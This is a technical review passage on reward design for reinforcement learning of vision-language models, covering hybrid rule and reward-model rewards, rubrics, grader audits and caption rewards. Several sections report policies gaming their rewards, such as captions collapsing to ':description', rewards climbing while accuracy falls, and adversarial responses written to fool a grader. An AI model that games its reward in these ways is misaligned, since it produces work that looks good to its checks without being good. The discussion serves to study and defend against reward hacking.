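The checklist reward added 1.6 points and the gate and scaling another 1.2, although the score on one test, LogicVista, fell from 54.0 to 51.9 in that last step. PEARL also improved a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, raising its average from 62.0 to 63.5, whereas GRPO lowered it to 61.1. A denser checklist, with more questions based on a detailed description of each image, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 45.5, probably because many of the extra questions had little to do with the problem.

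### Falling back from a rule to a model

Scores don't need to be added together if each prompt uses only one of them. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025) uses a rule for questions with a checkable answer and a reward model for open-ended ones. All the responses in a group then get their main score from the same source, so the reward model can't raise the score of a fluent wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The BaseReward hybrid, by contrast, can mix both sources within one group.

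Gulhane and Indurthi trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 21,192 questions, about a quarter of them open-ended. They added a format reward and a length penalty to the reward, without weighting any of the terms. The penalty applies to wrong responses shorter than the shortest correct one in the group, because the policy had been drifting toward short, incomplete answers. The table shows the average score on three visual mathematics tests, each run with three random seeds.

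| Reward | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.3 |
| Reward model for everything, with format | 42.3 |
| Rule, falling back on text similarity, with format | 43.8 |
| Rule, falling back on the reward model | 44.4 |
| The same, with format | 45.1 |
| The same, with format and length penalty | 45.5 |

Most of the gain came without the format and length terms, which together added about one point. The length penalty raised the MathVerse score from 41.9 to 44.5 but lowered the MATH-Vision score from 25.9 to 24.1. On MMMU, a test of many subjects, the model trained with the full reward finished slightly below its starting score.

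The comparison shows that adding a rule to the reward model improves results in mathematics. It doesn't show how much the reward model contributes, because the researchers report no run with the rule alone. The text-similarity version replaced a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 22-million-parameter model and scored within 1.3 points of the version that used the reward model.

With fallback, differences in reward scale can give some prompts more influence than others. Gulhane and Indurthi subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so that a prompt's difficulty doesn't give it extra influence. But if a reward model's scores spread over several points, open-ended prompts would then produce larger updates than mathematics prompts, which a rule scores as 0 or 1. Dividing by the standard deviation would fix that but bring back the amplified noise.

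### Keeping model scores within bands

HERO, a method from Meta, uses the rule and the reward model on every response but lets the reward model move a score only within a narrow band. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, first separate the responses that the rule accepts from those it rejects. Within each set, they rescale the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If s is the rescaled score, then

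reward = −α + 2α × s for rejected responses

reward = 1 − β + 2β × s for accepted responses

With α and β both at 0.05, rejected responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose two correct responses have reward-model scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Their rewards are 0.95, 1.05, 0.05 and −0.05, and their advantages are +0.90, +1.09, −0.90 and −1.09. The wrong response with a score of 0.9 still gets a clearly negative advantage, although its reward-model score is the highest of the four.

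Tao and colleagues compared the bands with weighted sums by training a 4-billion-parameter text model on 2,000 mathematics problems. The 250 problems in HardVerify-Math have answers that are difficult to check with rules, so GPT-4o graded the model's responses to them.

| Reward | Four easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Rule alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
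| Sum, rule's weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, rule's weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, rule's weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Bands | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Bands and prompt weighting | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best weighted sum was hardly better than the rule alone, while the bands gained several points. The large gain on HardVerify-Math did not appear in every training setup. When the training problems were hard to check, HERO scored 59.0 on that test and the reward model alone 59.2. With a different base model trained on the easily checked problems, HERO scored 28.4 and the rule alone 31.6. HERO still had the best average on the easily checked tests in both cases.

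Bands don't limit the reward model's influence when every response falls into the same band. If the rule rejects all four responses, their rewards differ by at most 0.1, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales those differences up to full-size advantages whatever the value of α. Tao and colleagues count this as a strength because it provides a signal where a rule provides none. Using the reward model to grade only the rejected responses, and giving accepted ones a reward of 1, was enough to reach 61.4 on the easily checked tests.

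It is also a risk, because in those groups the policy trains against the reward model alone. When the researchers trained this way for a whole run on problems that were hard to check, the average reward climbed from below 5 to over 30 in 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100.

The bands also keep the rule's mistakes. On one set of difficult answers, the most accurate rule that Tao and colleagues tested rejected 32% of the correct ones. HERO would put these in the lower band, where the reward model can rank them above wrong answers but never above an answer the rule accepted.

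Prompt weighting, the last row of the table, multiplies the rewards for a prompt by a larger number when the reward model's scores vary more. With the paper's formula, this should have no effect in standard GRPO, because all the responses to a prompt share the multiplier and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The measured gain could be real if the code applies the multiplier after the division or skips the division, but otherwise it is probably due to chance.

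### Averaging scorers and choosing among them

Another way to limit a reward model's errors is to average several. If each of m scorers has random errors of typical size s, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, the error of the average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

Averaging four scorers whose errors are independent and equally large halves the standard deviation of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 79% of a single scorer's, and adding more scorers can't bring it below 71%. Reward models trained on similar preference data are likely to share errors, such as scoring long answers too highly. Averaging works best on independent random errors, which do the least damage in training, and leaves the shared errors that a policy can learn to exploit. It also multiplies the compute needed for scoring.

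Argos, the verifier in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025), combines scorers that measure different things. The model being trained learns to mark points in the image as it reasons, such as the coordinates of a car it is counting. For each sample, a multimodal model reads a description of the available scorers and picks the suitable ones. Answers can be scored by an exact match, a numerical check with a 5% tolerance, or a language model that compares meanings. To score each point, an object detector and a segmentation model outline the named object, and the point earns 1 if it falls inside the outline. To score the reasoning, a larger model reads it, and the score is the probability this larger model then assigns to the answer given by the model being trained.

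A gate then combines the scores. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets a weighted average:

reward = (accuracy + grounding + 0.1 × reasoning) / 2.1

A correct answer with badly placed points and poor reasoning still gets 1/2.1 = 0.48, and one with perfect scores gets 1.

Choosing which scorers to apply avoids checks that make no sense, such as running an object detector on a bar chart. Argos uses a different pointing model for bar charts. But the choice depends partly on the response, since Argos checks points only when the response contains them. A policy might learn to omit low-confidence points unless a missing score counts as zero.

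In a small ablation with about 1,500 training samples, Tan and colleagues compared the full reward with versions that lacked some of its parts.

| Reward | BLINK | CV-Bench | HallusionBench | CounterCurate | Household tasks (Alfred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 55.8 | 77.5 | 48.0 | 82.5 | 13.1 |
| Answer and grounding | 56.9 | 76.9 | 48.7 | 81.9 | 14.0 |
| Full reward | 57.6 | 79.5 | 49.1 | 81.9 | 14.3 |

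The full reward did best on seven of the study's eight tests, but never beat rewarding the answer alone by more than 2 points. Rewarding the answer alone did best on the eighth, CounterCurate, which asks simple left-or-right and up-or-down questions. In another run, the accuracy of the points dropped rapidly when only the answer earned a reward, so the extra terms protected the behavior they measured. Neither experiment tests the choice of scorers, because neither compares it with a fixed set. Tan and colleagues also argue mathematically that combining complementary scorers suppresses noise, but the formula above shows how much this depends on the scorers making different mistakes.

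### How developers set the weights

Most of these weights are round numbers that the developers chose by hand. For example, *MM-VeriAgent* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to detect misinformation in posts that pair an image with text. It assigns weights of 0.3 each to format and to deciding whether the post is fake, and 2.0 each to identifying the type of falsehood and to citing the right evidence. The evidence counts only if the type is correct. Removing the evidence reward lowered accuracy at identifying the type from 70.4% to 66.1%, which supports including it but gives little indication of whether 2.0 is the right weight.

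| Method | Weights or limits | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | Accuracy 1, format 0.5 | The filter on groups |
| *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* | None | Which components to include |
| Argos | Accuracy 1, grounding 1, reasoning 0.1 | Which components to include |
| MM-VeriAgent | 0.3, 0.3, 2.0, 2.0 | Whether to include evidence |
| *Knowledge-to-Verification* | Answer 6, format up to 0.75, reasoning up to 1 | The answer's weight, from 2 to 10 |
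| PEARL | Checklist 0.1 | The checklist's weight, from 0 to 1 |
| HERO | Bands of ±0.05 or ±0.1 | Band width and prompt weighting |

Yuan and colleagues tried five weights for the answer, and accuracy on the agriculture test stayed between 62.0% and 63.2%. The weight on PEARL's checklist made more difference, with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 giving averages of 44.8, 47.9, 46.2 and 45.2. Zhang and colleagues compared these weights on the same six tests they use for their main results, so the advantage of 0.1 may be somewhat overstated. They also caution that the best weight could change with the learning rate or the number of responses.

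The difference makes sense because the weights enter the calculation at different points. Yuan and colleagues apply theirs before group normalization, which they credit for the stable results. In a group with right and wrong answers, correctness already dominates at a weight of 2, and in a group where all the answers agree, the weight cancels. PEARL applies its weight to an update that GRPO has already normalized, so a tenfold increase makes the checklist's contribution to the update ten times as large.

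Adaptive schemes set the weight from a measurement taken during training, such as PEARL's checklist average or the spread of scores in HERO. The weight can then adjust as the policy improves, but an error in the measurement changes the weight as well as the score. A simpler first step for any weighted sum is to record how much each component varies within groups and multiply that by its weight. If the judge's share of the total grows while the weights stay the same, the policy is increasingly being trained on the judge's score.

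## Tasks with a correct answer and tasks that are partly checkable

Developers of large multimodal models sort their training tasks by what a program can check, then choose a reward for each group. The *Pistis Technical Report* (September 2026) and the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report*, which the Chinese video company Kuaishou published in June 2026, list these choices in detail.

### How two current systems assign rewards

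| Task | Pistis | Keye-VL-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Exact match | Symbolic equivalence, with a judge for open-ended solutions |
| Charts | Exact match | Judge that knows the correct answer |
| Text reading | Exact match | Match after ignoring case, spaces and punctuation |
| Counting | No separate reward listed | Exact number |
| Boxes in images | IoU | IoU, with a penalty for duplicate boxes |
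| Intervals in videos | IoU | IoU |
| Spatial questions | No separate reward listed | Judge giving −1, 0 or 1 |
| Long documents | Judge | No separate reward listed |
| Web search | Judge | Correct final answer, sometimes with checks on intermediate results |

Both teams use a program to check answers that are numbers or coordinates, and mostly use a judge for sentences. Their methods differ largely because they collected different questions. The answers to Pistis's chart questions are numbers or option letters, so exact match is enough. Keye's chart questions are part of a broad mixture whose answers also include phrases and complete solutions, which a judge handles better.

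The order of training also differs. Keye begins with a general stage in which Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores almost everything, including mathematics. This judge compares the final answer with the correct one and penalizes factual errors and invalid deductions in the reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that the same model barely lowered its grades when the image was blacked out, but that weakness matters less when the judge has a correct answer for comparison. Keye's developers then train separate copies of the model on grounding (locating objects), spatial questions, mathematics, counting and text reading, mostly using rule-based rewards. A single final model learns from 13 specialists, including these.

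Pistis instead mixes its tasks in every batch. The GLM developers saw a run with two weak verifiers get worse even on science questions, whose verifier was sound. Training separate specialists should limit this kind of damage but doesn't eliminate it, because the final model copies whatever a badly rewarded specialist has learned.

Even where both teams use a rule, the rules can differ in strictness. If a sign reads "Main Street" and the response is "main street", a strict exact match gives 0 and Keye's rule gives 1. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) is more lenient. For text reading and charts, its reward is token-level F1, which measures how many words the response and the stored answer share. If the stored answer is "42 million dollars" and the response is "24 million dollars", two of the three words in each match, so the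 reward is 0.67. That seems far too generous for a chart, where the number is usually the main part of the answer.

Keye's reward for boxes uses both the average IoU and the lowest. If an image contains two dogs and the predicted boxes have IoUs of 0.9 and 0.3, the average of 0.6 looks acceptable, but the minimum shows that one box fits its dog poorly. The response reaches the high-reward range only if the minimum passes a threshold.

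### Why spatial questions divide developers

A question such as "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" has a short, definite answer. Keye's developers still use a judge for spatial questions because many answers involve orientation, interaction between objects or common sense about the scene. For example, "Where should the robot stand to hand over the cup?" has several good answers, which a single reference answer can't cover. The judge can give a partly right answer the middle grade of 0.

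*Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation* takes the opposite approach for spatial questions about several images. Its program maps each answer to a fixed label, such as "left", "above", "inside" or "not touching", and compares the labels. This works if the developers choose questions that a label can answer. The program also has to map "beneath" and "under" to the same label, and an answer such as "in front and slightly to the left" may not fit any label.

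A small set of labels also makes guessing easier, so developers who rewrite multiple-choice questions to reduce lucky guesses can reintroduce the problem if the new answers come from such a set. A rule is still the better choice for questions that a label can answer, but those questions are only part of what people mean by spatial reasoning.

### Evidence that the assignment matters

Sarch and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained their model, Vero, with a reward chosen for each task and compared it with a version trained with one rule for every task. The single rule gave a reward of 1 if the response matched the stored answer, ignoring case and surrounding spaces, or if the Math-Verify library found the two equivalent. Choosing the reward by task raised the overall average from 51.8 to 57.2 and improved scores in every task category.

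The largest gain was in captioning and instruction following, which is unsurprising, since the single rule would give nearly every caption a score of 0. The experiment shows that an answer matcher built for mathematics doesn't work for every task, but not that Vero's reward for each task is the best one.

Pistis's results are consistent with graded rules being useful, but they are weaker evidence. On six tests of locating objects or events, where the training reward was IoU, the 27-billion-parameter Pistis model averaged 80.5, compared with 76.4 for the model it started from. On 24 other tests, the averages were 82.3 and 82.0. Results on charts, where the reward was exact match, were mixed. The score on ChartQA fell from 86.1 to 84.8, while the score on the reasoning questions of CharXiv, a harder chart test, rose from 77.7 to 80.7. Pistis went through a large round of training on written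 examples before reinforcement learning, so these changes can't be attributed to the rewards alone.

### Making tasks checkable

Developers can rewrite existing questions, discard those that are hard to check, or create new ones with known answers.

#### Rewriting multiple-choice questions

Pistis's developers use a language model to turn multiple-choice questions into open ones to reduce reward hacking. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, require a vision-language model to confirm first that the question still makes sense without its options and has only one correct answer. They applied this test to three public training sets.

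| Training set | Multiple choice before | After rewriting | After also removing easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 31.8% | 8.8% | 13.7% |
| OpenMMR | 22.1% | 6.5% | 8.4% |
| DeepVision | 48.4% | 13.2% | 15.2% |

About 70% of the multiple-choice questions in each set could be asked without their answer options. The rest are probably harder than average, and their share rose again when the researchers kept only questions on which at least one of eight trial responses failed an essential requirement.

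Some multiple-choice questions can't be answered without their options, such as "Which of these four patterns folds into the cube?" In others, the options show how precise the answer must be. If a question asks how tall a tower is and offers 50, 100, 150 and 200 meters, an estimate of 96 meters is close enough to choose 100. Without the options, a rule might compare 96 with a stored answer of 100 and give a reward of 0.

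Rewriting multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones therefore makes the answers harder to guess but also harder to check, because the rule may not recognize the wording of a correct phrase. Rewriting is clearly worthwhile for numerical questions. For answers in ordinary language, it helps only if the matching is good, which often means using a model to compare meanings.

#### Discarding what a program can't check

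Pistis's developers began with about 80,000 candidate science and mathematics problems and removed the ones that asked for a proof. They then filtered the set further and added questions from other sources, ending with about 30,000 for reinforcement learning. Removing proofs makes the reward more reliable, but the model gets no practice writing them in this phase. A high score on the remaining problems is weak evidence that it can write a sound argument.

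#### Building tasks with known answers

Keye's developers generate pairs of images that differ by controlled changes made by a program, and the model must report what changed. Because the program made the changes, it can also check the report. The model draws boxes around the changed regions in photographs, and lists the edits in a fixed format for geometry figures, chemical formulas and circuit diagrams.

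A model asked to find what changed between two images could succeed by comparing pixels, without understanding either image. The developers therefore redraw the second image with different colors, layout or viewpoint, none of which counts as a change. Some pairs contain no real change, and for these the model earns its reward by reporting no changes.

The reward for boxes has three parts:

reward = a × F + b × (sum of matched IoUs / larger number of boxes) − c × duplicates

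F measures how completely and accurately the predicted boxes match the true ones, and a, b and c are weights. Suppose three regions changed and the model finds two of them, with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.6. The middle fraction is 1.4/3 = 0.47. If the model adds four boxes in random places, it has made six predictions and the fraction falls to 1.4/6 = 0.23. VLM-R1 needed a similar correction after its model learned to predict far too many boxes.

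For video, a tool called FrameForge generates clips with known timestamps, counts and event orders. Keye's video reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 samples, combining these clips with natural ones, and raised general video scores by roughly one point. That gain is for the whole stage, so the contribution of the synthetic clips is unknown. Generated tasks give very reliable rewards, but finding planted differences is a narrower skill than understanding a street scene, so the gains may not carry over to natural scenes.

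### Tasks that are only partly checkable

Training reveals that some tasks that seem fully checkable are only partly so. In chart-to-code, a model receives a picture of a chart and writes a program that redraws it. A correct program is available, so a rule can measure how closely the text of the model's program matches it. But two different programs can draw the same chart, and one wrong digit can double the height of a bar while changing almost none of the text.

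*Visual-ERM* (2026) examines this problem for charts and tables. Visibly wrong outputs received nearly perfect scores for text similarity. They also received nearly perfect image-similarity scores from DINO, a vision model trained to ignore shifts in position and scale, which are what matter in a bar chart. When the researchers trained a policy on either kind of score, the reward rose quickly and then leveled off without a matching improvement in the drawn charts. Their reward model, built to judge whether two images are visually equivalent, led to the largest gains. Because the same model identified the errors in the examples, the gains on separate tests are better evidence than the examples.

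Agent tasks are partly checkable because a program can often check the result but not whether it is what the user wanted. If a user asks an agent to book a quiet table for two, a program can confirm that the booking exists, and a judge can assess whether the agent respected the request. Keye's reward for tool use combines checks of this kind across more than 150 simulated services. The developers also randomize tool names so the model can't rely on memorized ones.

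In a web search, the final answer may be checkable even when the quality of each step is not. GRPO would reinforce every step of a successful search, including a needless repeat of an earlier query. Pistis identifies steps that are malformed, repeated or of no use later in the search, and does not rate the quality of the others. The tokens in the identified steps get an advantage of zero instead of a positive one if the search succeeds, and keep their negative advantage if it fails.

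### Rubrics that combine programs and judges

A rubric lets developers divide one answer into parts. Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that checking a final answer is the same as using a rubric with one criterion. With more criteria, developers can have a judge give one overall score for the whole rubric, or score each criterion separately and add up the results. Separate scores give more control, but developers then have to tune the weight of each criterion.

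RLR³, a method from Yu and colleagues at Huawei, scores each criterion separately, using either a program or a judge. Several large models each propose a rubric for a question, and the method merges these rubrics, keeping the criteria that appear in most of them. When a trusted reference answer exists, it must satisfy every essential criterion. This check catches rubrics that would penalize a correct response.

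If a criterion concerns a definite value, a language model extracts that value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The program can compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, boxes and points. For any other criterion, the same model judges the response against a written reference and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. In the data used to train this model, the program checked 61% of the criteria, and questions had about three criteria on average.

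This model doesn't see the target during extraction, because it might copy the target instead of finding the answer in the response. It never sees the image, because it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that didn't give one.

They also forbid rubric writers to have the extractor return a judgment as if it were an extracted value. For example, if a writer asked the extractor whether the response describes a man's hat and position correctly, and had a program compare the answer with "true", the program would only repeat the language model's judgment.

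#### A chart question, step by step

Suppose a bar chart shows a café's monthly sales in thousands of dollars. June is the highest at 48 and January the lowest at 30. The question is "Which month had the highest sales, and how far above the lowest month was it?" A rubric might have three criteria.

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Scored by | Target or reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the month with the highest sales | Essential | 3 | Program | June |
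| Gives the difference | Essential | 3 | Program | 18 |
| Explains how the difference follows from the bars | Additional | 1 | Judge | June is 48 and January 30, so the difference is 18 |

The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, but it is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. It is also zero if the response repeats itself endlessly, mixes languages or exceeds the length limit.

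| Response | Month | Difference | Explanation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June at 48, January at 30, so 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | +1.15 |
| June, by 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | +0.84 |
| June at 48, January at 32, so 16 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Describes tall and short bars, with no month or number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.99 |

For the response that gives the wrong value for January, the extractor returns 16 and the program compares it with 18. For the vague description, the extractor returns nothing, so the program gives 0 for both values. Checking only the final answer would have given advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. With the rubric, the correct response that shows where its number came from also scores higher than the one that doesn't.

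The gate also discards information. The response that misread January named the right month and came close to the correct difference, yet it scores no higher than the response with no answer. Without the gate, it would have earned 3.5 points and an advantage of −0.23. With yes-or-no checks like these, the rubric ranks correct responses but doesn't help the policy learn from questions it always gets wrong.

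#### Rescaling graded criteria

Graded scores can be too close together. When a model transcribes a page, a response with one mistake and a response with ten may both score above 0.9. Yu and colleagues therefore stretch the scores within each group of responses. If all the scores are above a chosen threshold, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 become 1, 0.75 and 0.5. If no score is above the threshold, they stretch the scores to run from 0 to 0.5.

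Because the gate uses the stretched scores, it can reward poor responses and give nearly correct ones zero. Three boxes with IoUs of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 are stretched to 0.5, 0.17 and 0, so the best one counts as partly correct and can earn a reward. This helps on a hard question, because it gives the policy something to learn from. But if a question has two essential transcriptions, a response in the group above that scores 0.97 on both gets 0.75 on both after stretching. Both criteria then count as only partly satisfied, so the reward is zero. Such cases may be rare with about three criteria per question, but developers who copy the formula should check for them.

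### Results of rubric training

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open vision-language model, for up to 1,000 steps on each of the three training sets. They compared RLR³ with ordinary rule-based training by average score on 15 benchmarks. The model averaged 73.5 before this training.

| Training set | Rule-based | RLR³ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | +1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | +1.7 |
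| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | +0.8 |

RLR³ did better on all three, but reinforcement learning of either kind produced most of the improvement over the original model. According to the paper's discussion, the advantage of RLR³ was smallest on OpenMMR, but in the paper's results it was smallest on DeepVision. The paper may have switched the names, since its suggested explanation is a large number of visual puzzles, and its training details mention puzzles in DeepVision.

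The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks used to compare the methods. This makes both methods look better than they would on new tests. It may have helped rule-based training more than RLR³, because rule-based training more often peaked early and then declined. Differences of one or two points between single runs could still be due to chance.

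RLR³ scored higher than the rule on some benchmarks and lower on others. With ViRL, the score on a counting test rose from 87.3 under the rule to 93.2 under RLR³. With DeepVision, the score on DynaMath, a mathematics test, fell from 80.0 to 76.4. Across three chart-reading measures and the three training sets, RLR³ did better in five of nine comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one.

Besides adding criteria, RLR³ also uses a language model to extract the answer, while the rule-based version uses a fixed program. Part of RLR³'s advantage could therefore come from recognizing correct answers that the fixed program missed.

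*Genesis* (2026) better isolates the effect of the rubric by training a 32-billion-parameter model twice on the same synthetic images and questions, once with a reward for the answer and once with added scores for the reasoning. A language model, Qwen3-32B, scored whether each step followed from the previous one, whether the response covered the steps of a reference solution, and whether the steps contradicted each other.

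| Reward | MathVista | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | EMMA | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 82.20 | 75.22 | 66.42 | 45.23 | 66.22 |
| Answer and rubric | 82.40 | 75.44 | 66.47 | 46.48 | 68.46 |

The rubric helped slightly on all of these tests, most clearly on EMMA and LogicVista, though the 2.24-point gain on LogicVista amounts to only about ten questions. The paper emphasizes an 18.6-point improvement over the original model on MMMU-Pro, but the rubric contributed only 0.05 points of that. The rest came with the new training data and the ordinary answer reward.

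The effect may be small partly because the judge, Qwen3-32B, takes only text. It can check whether a conclusion follows from "there are six black spots" but not whether there are six. Scoring a solution by how much of a reference solution it covers can also penalize a correct solution that takes a shorter route. Genesis and RLR³ both provide evidence that rubrics help modestly when the final answer is already checkable. Rubrics could plausibly help more when it isn't, but neither experiment tests that.

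### Auditing the grader

The reliability of rubric scores depends on the model that applies the rubric. Yu and colleagues trained their grading model on criterion scores from several stronger models. Training raised its agreement with those models' combined labels from 71.7% to 95.0% of criteria, but it still made at least one mistake on about one response in eight.

They then tested the grader on 1,000 responses designed to deserve no credit on at least some criteria. Some discussed the problem without giving an answer, some were irrelevant, and some gave a plausible wrong answer. The rest were adversarial responses, which the researchers wrote using patterns they had found that fool the grader. The table gives the false-positive rate for each type.

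| Grader | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| With access to the image | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| With no limits on what it sees | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Without the program | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Each safeguard helped with every type of response. The differences are only a few points, with 250 responses per type, so any one of them could be partly due to chance, but it is reassuring that they all favor the safeguards. On ordinary responses, all four graders were about equally accurate, at roughly 95%, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no reason to prefer one grader over another.

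In one example, the question was which part of a coal-fired power plant makes steam. The response described the process at length and mentioned "the main heat exchange vessel", but never named the boiler. The extractor found no answer, so the program scored it 0. A judge without the program reasoned that the description matched a boiler and gave full credit.

The program offers limited protection because a language model still extracts what the program checks. On adversarial responses, RLR³ wrongly credited 21.4% of the criteria checked by a program and 13.7% of those left to the judge. In one kind of attack, the response derives several candidate answers and then selects a wrong one. If the extractor picks out the correct candidate instead, the program finds a match and wrongly gives credit. On plausible wrong answers, the program had the lower error rate, at 3.2% against 8.7% for the judge.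 The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different criteria, but it is evidence against treating extraction plus a program as safe from exploitation.

The audit also used responses written to fool the grader, not responses a policy produced during training. It shows which tricks would earn reward, but not how soon a policy would find them.

Hiding the image has a drawback too, since the judge can't check visual details that its written reference leaves out. *Think with Structured Grounding* (2026), which trains models to read charts and tables, therefore shows its judge the image but has it check only the observations that the policy writes down. A separate reward scores the answer.

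With the answer reward alone, the model scored 52.30 on ChartQAPro, a difficult chart test, and 82.91 on TableVQA-Bench. With weights of 0.90 for the answer and 0.05 each for format and the judge's check, it scored 54.83 and 85.74. The researchers added the format and judge rewards at the same time, so the judge's check may account for only part of the gain. The choice of judge made little difference, and a cheaper open model worked well enough.

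## Tasks without a correct answer: captions, reports and generated images

A task can lack a single correct answer for three reasons, and each calls for a different source of reward.

People can state the same fact in many ways, as when one radiologist writes "the heart is enlarged" and another writes "cardiomegaly". The reward has to match facts instead of characters, so it usually needs a model that extracts the findings or a judge that compares the response with a reference.

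Good descriptions of the same image can also include different facts. One good description of the street photograph covers the seven cars and the traffic light, while another covers the weather and the shop fronts. Comparing descriptions with a single reference penalizes those that include different facts from the reference. Developers can instead test whether a description does what any good description should, such as letting a reader answer questions about the photograph.

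Finally, people may like one generated image much better than another as a matter of taste, even when both show everything in the prompt. No fact determines which image is better, so a reward model trained on people's preferences is the natural source of the reward.

Most real tasks mix these reasons. An image generator has to include the right contents and make a picture people like, and a reward for one doesn't measure the other.

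### Captions

#### Comparing words with a reference

The oldest automatic scores for captions count the words that a response shares with a reference. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. BLEU counts matching n-grams, which are runs of one, two, three or four words. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond N-grams*, use a BLEU-style reward with two parts:

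precision = Σ min(count in response, count in reference) / n-grams in response

brevity = min(1, e^(1 − reference length / response length))

The minimum prevents a policy from raising its reward by repeating a matching word. If the reference is "Seven cars wait at a red light", the response "cars cars cars cars" gets credit for one of its four words instead of all four. The brevity factor penalizes short responses. "Red light" has perfect precision, but its brevity factor is e^(1 − 7/2) ≈ 0.08.

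Neither part helps with synonyms, as two captions for the same reference show.

| Caption | Single words matched | Word pairs matched |
|---|---|---|
| Six cars wait at a red light | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 |
| Seven vehicles are stopped at a traffic signal | 3 of 8 | 1 of 7 |

The caption with the wrong count scores far higher than the correct one, so GRPO would reinforce the incorrect caption. A caption about the shop fronts would score close to zero even if every word were true. Longer captions make the problem worse because they involve more choices of wording and content.

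#### Asking a model for a grade

An AI judge can grade a caption without matching its words to a reference, or without any reference at all. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested two such judges by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO to write detailed captions.

One grader was UnifiedReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned to score images and text. When it supplied the reward, the captions got steadily shorter until the policy wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues blame UnifiedReward's training data, which included many short captions from image-generation datasets. The other grader was an ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a grading prompt. It gave long captions higher scores, and the policy learned to write long passages that had little to do with the image.

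The two graders failed in opposite directions, so a developer has to find out which way a grader is biased before choosing a correction for length. But both graders were small, and a stronger judge might have done better.

#### Answering questions from the caption alone

Xing and colleagues' own method, CapRL, replaces the grade with an indirect check. A large vision-language model first writes multiple-choice questions about each image. A smaller one tries every question with and without the image, and the researchers keep only those it answers correctly with the image and wrongly without it. During training, the policy writes a caption without seeing the questions. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, then answers questions using only the caption:

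reward = correct answers / questions asked

For the street photograph, the questions might be about the number of cars and the color of the traffic light. If the text-only model answers six of eight correctly, the caption's reward is 0.75. The program shuffles the options each time because the text-only model is more likely to choose options in some positions. The average on five tests was 47.3 with one question per caption and 48.4 with four.

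Training needs few questions per image. With one stored question for each of 20,000 images, the average rose from 40.6 to 48.0, and with three it reached 48.5. Because the policy has no access to the question when it describes an image, training probably pushes it to describe everything.

Xing and colleagues compared the rewards by having a text-only model answer questions from 11 benchmarks using the trained policies' captions.

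| Captions from | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, original | 39.9 |
| Trained with UnifiedReward | 38.4 |
| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 |
| Trained with CapRL | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, original | 48.3 |

With CapRL, a 3-billion-parameter model matched one 24 times its size. The test favors CapRL, though, because it measures almost exactly what CapRL's reward measures. Better evidence comes from using the captions as training data. The researchers recaptioned a million images in an existing dataset with the CapRL model, then trained one model on the old captions and another on the new ones. The new captions raised the average over 12 benchmarks from 57.1 to 59.9. This shows that the captions are useful, but it doesn't compare CapRL with judge-based rewards, because no model was trained on captions from the judge-trained policies.

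#### What the questions miss

A caption gets a higher reward when it includes a fact needed to answer one of the questions. An invented detail lowers the reward only if it leads the text-only model to choose a wrong option. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video and measured accuracy separately from completeness.

| Test | Completeness, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
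|---|---|---|
| HAT, images | 59.3 → 73.7 | 79.3 → 80.5 |
| Dream-1K, video | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
| CaReBench objects, video | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 |

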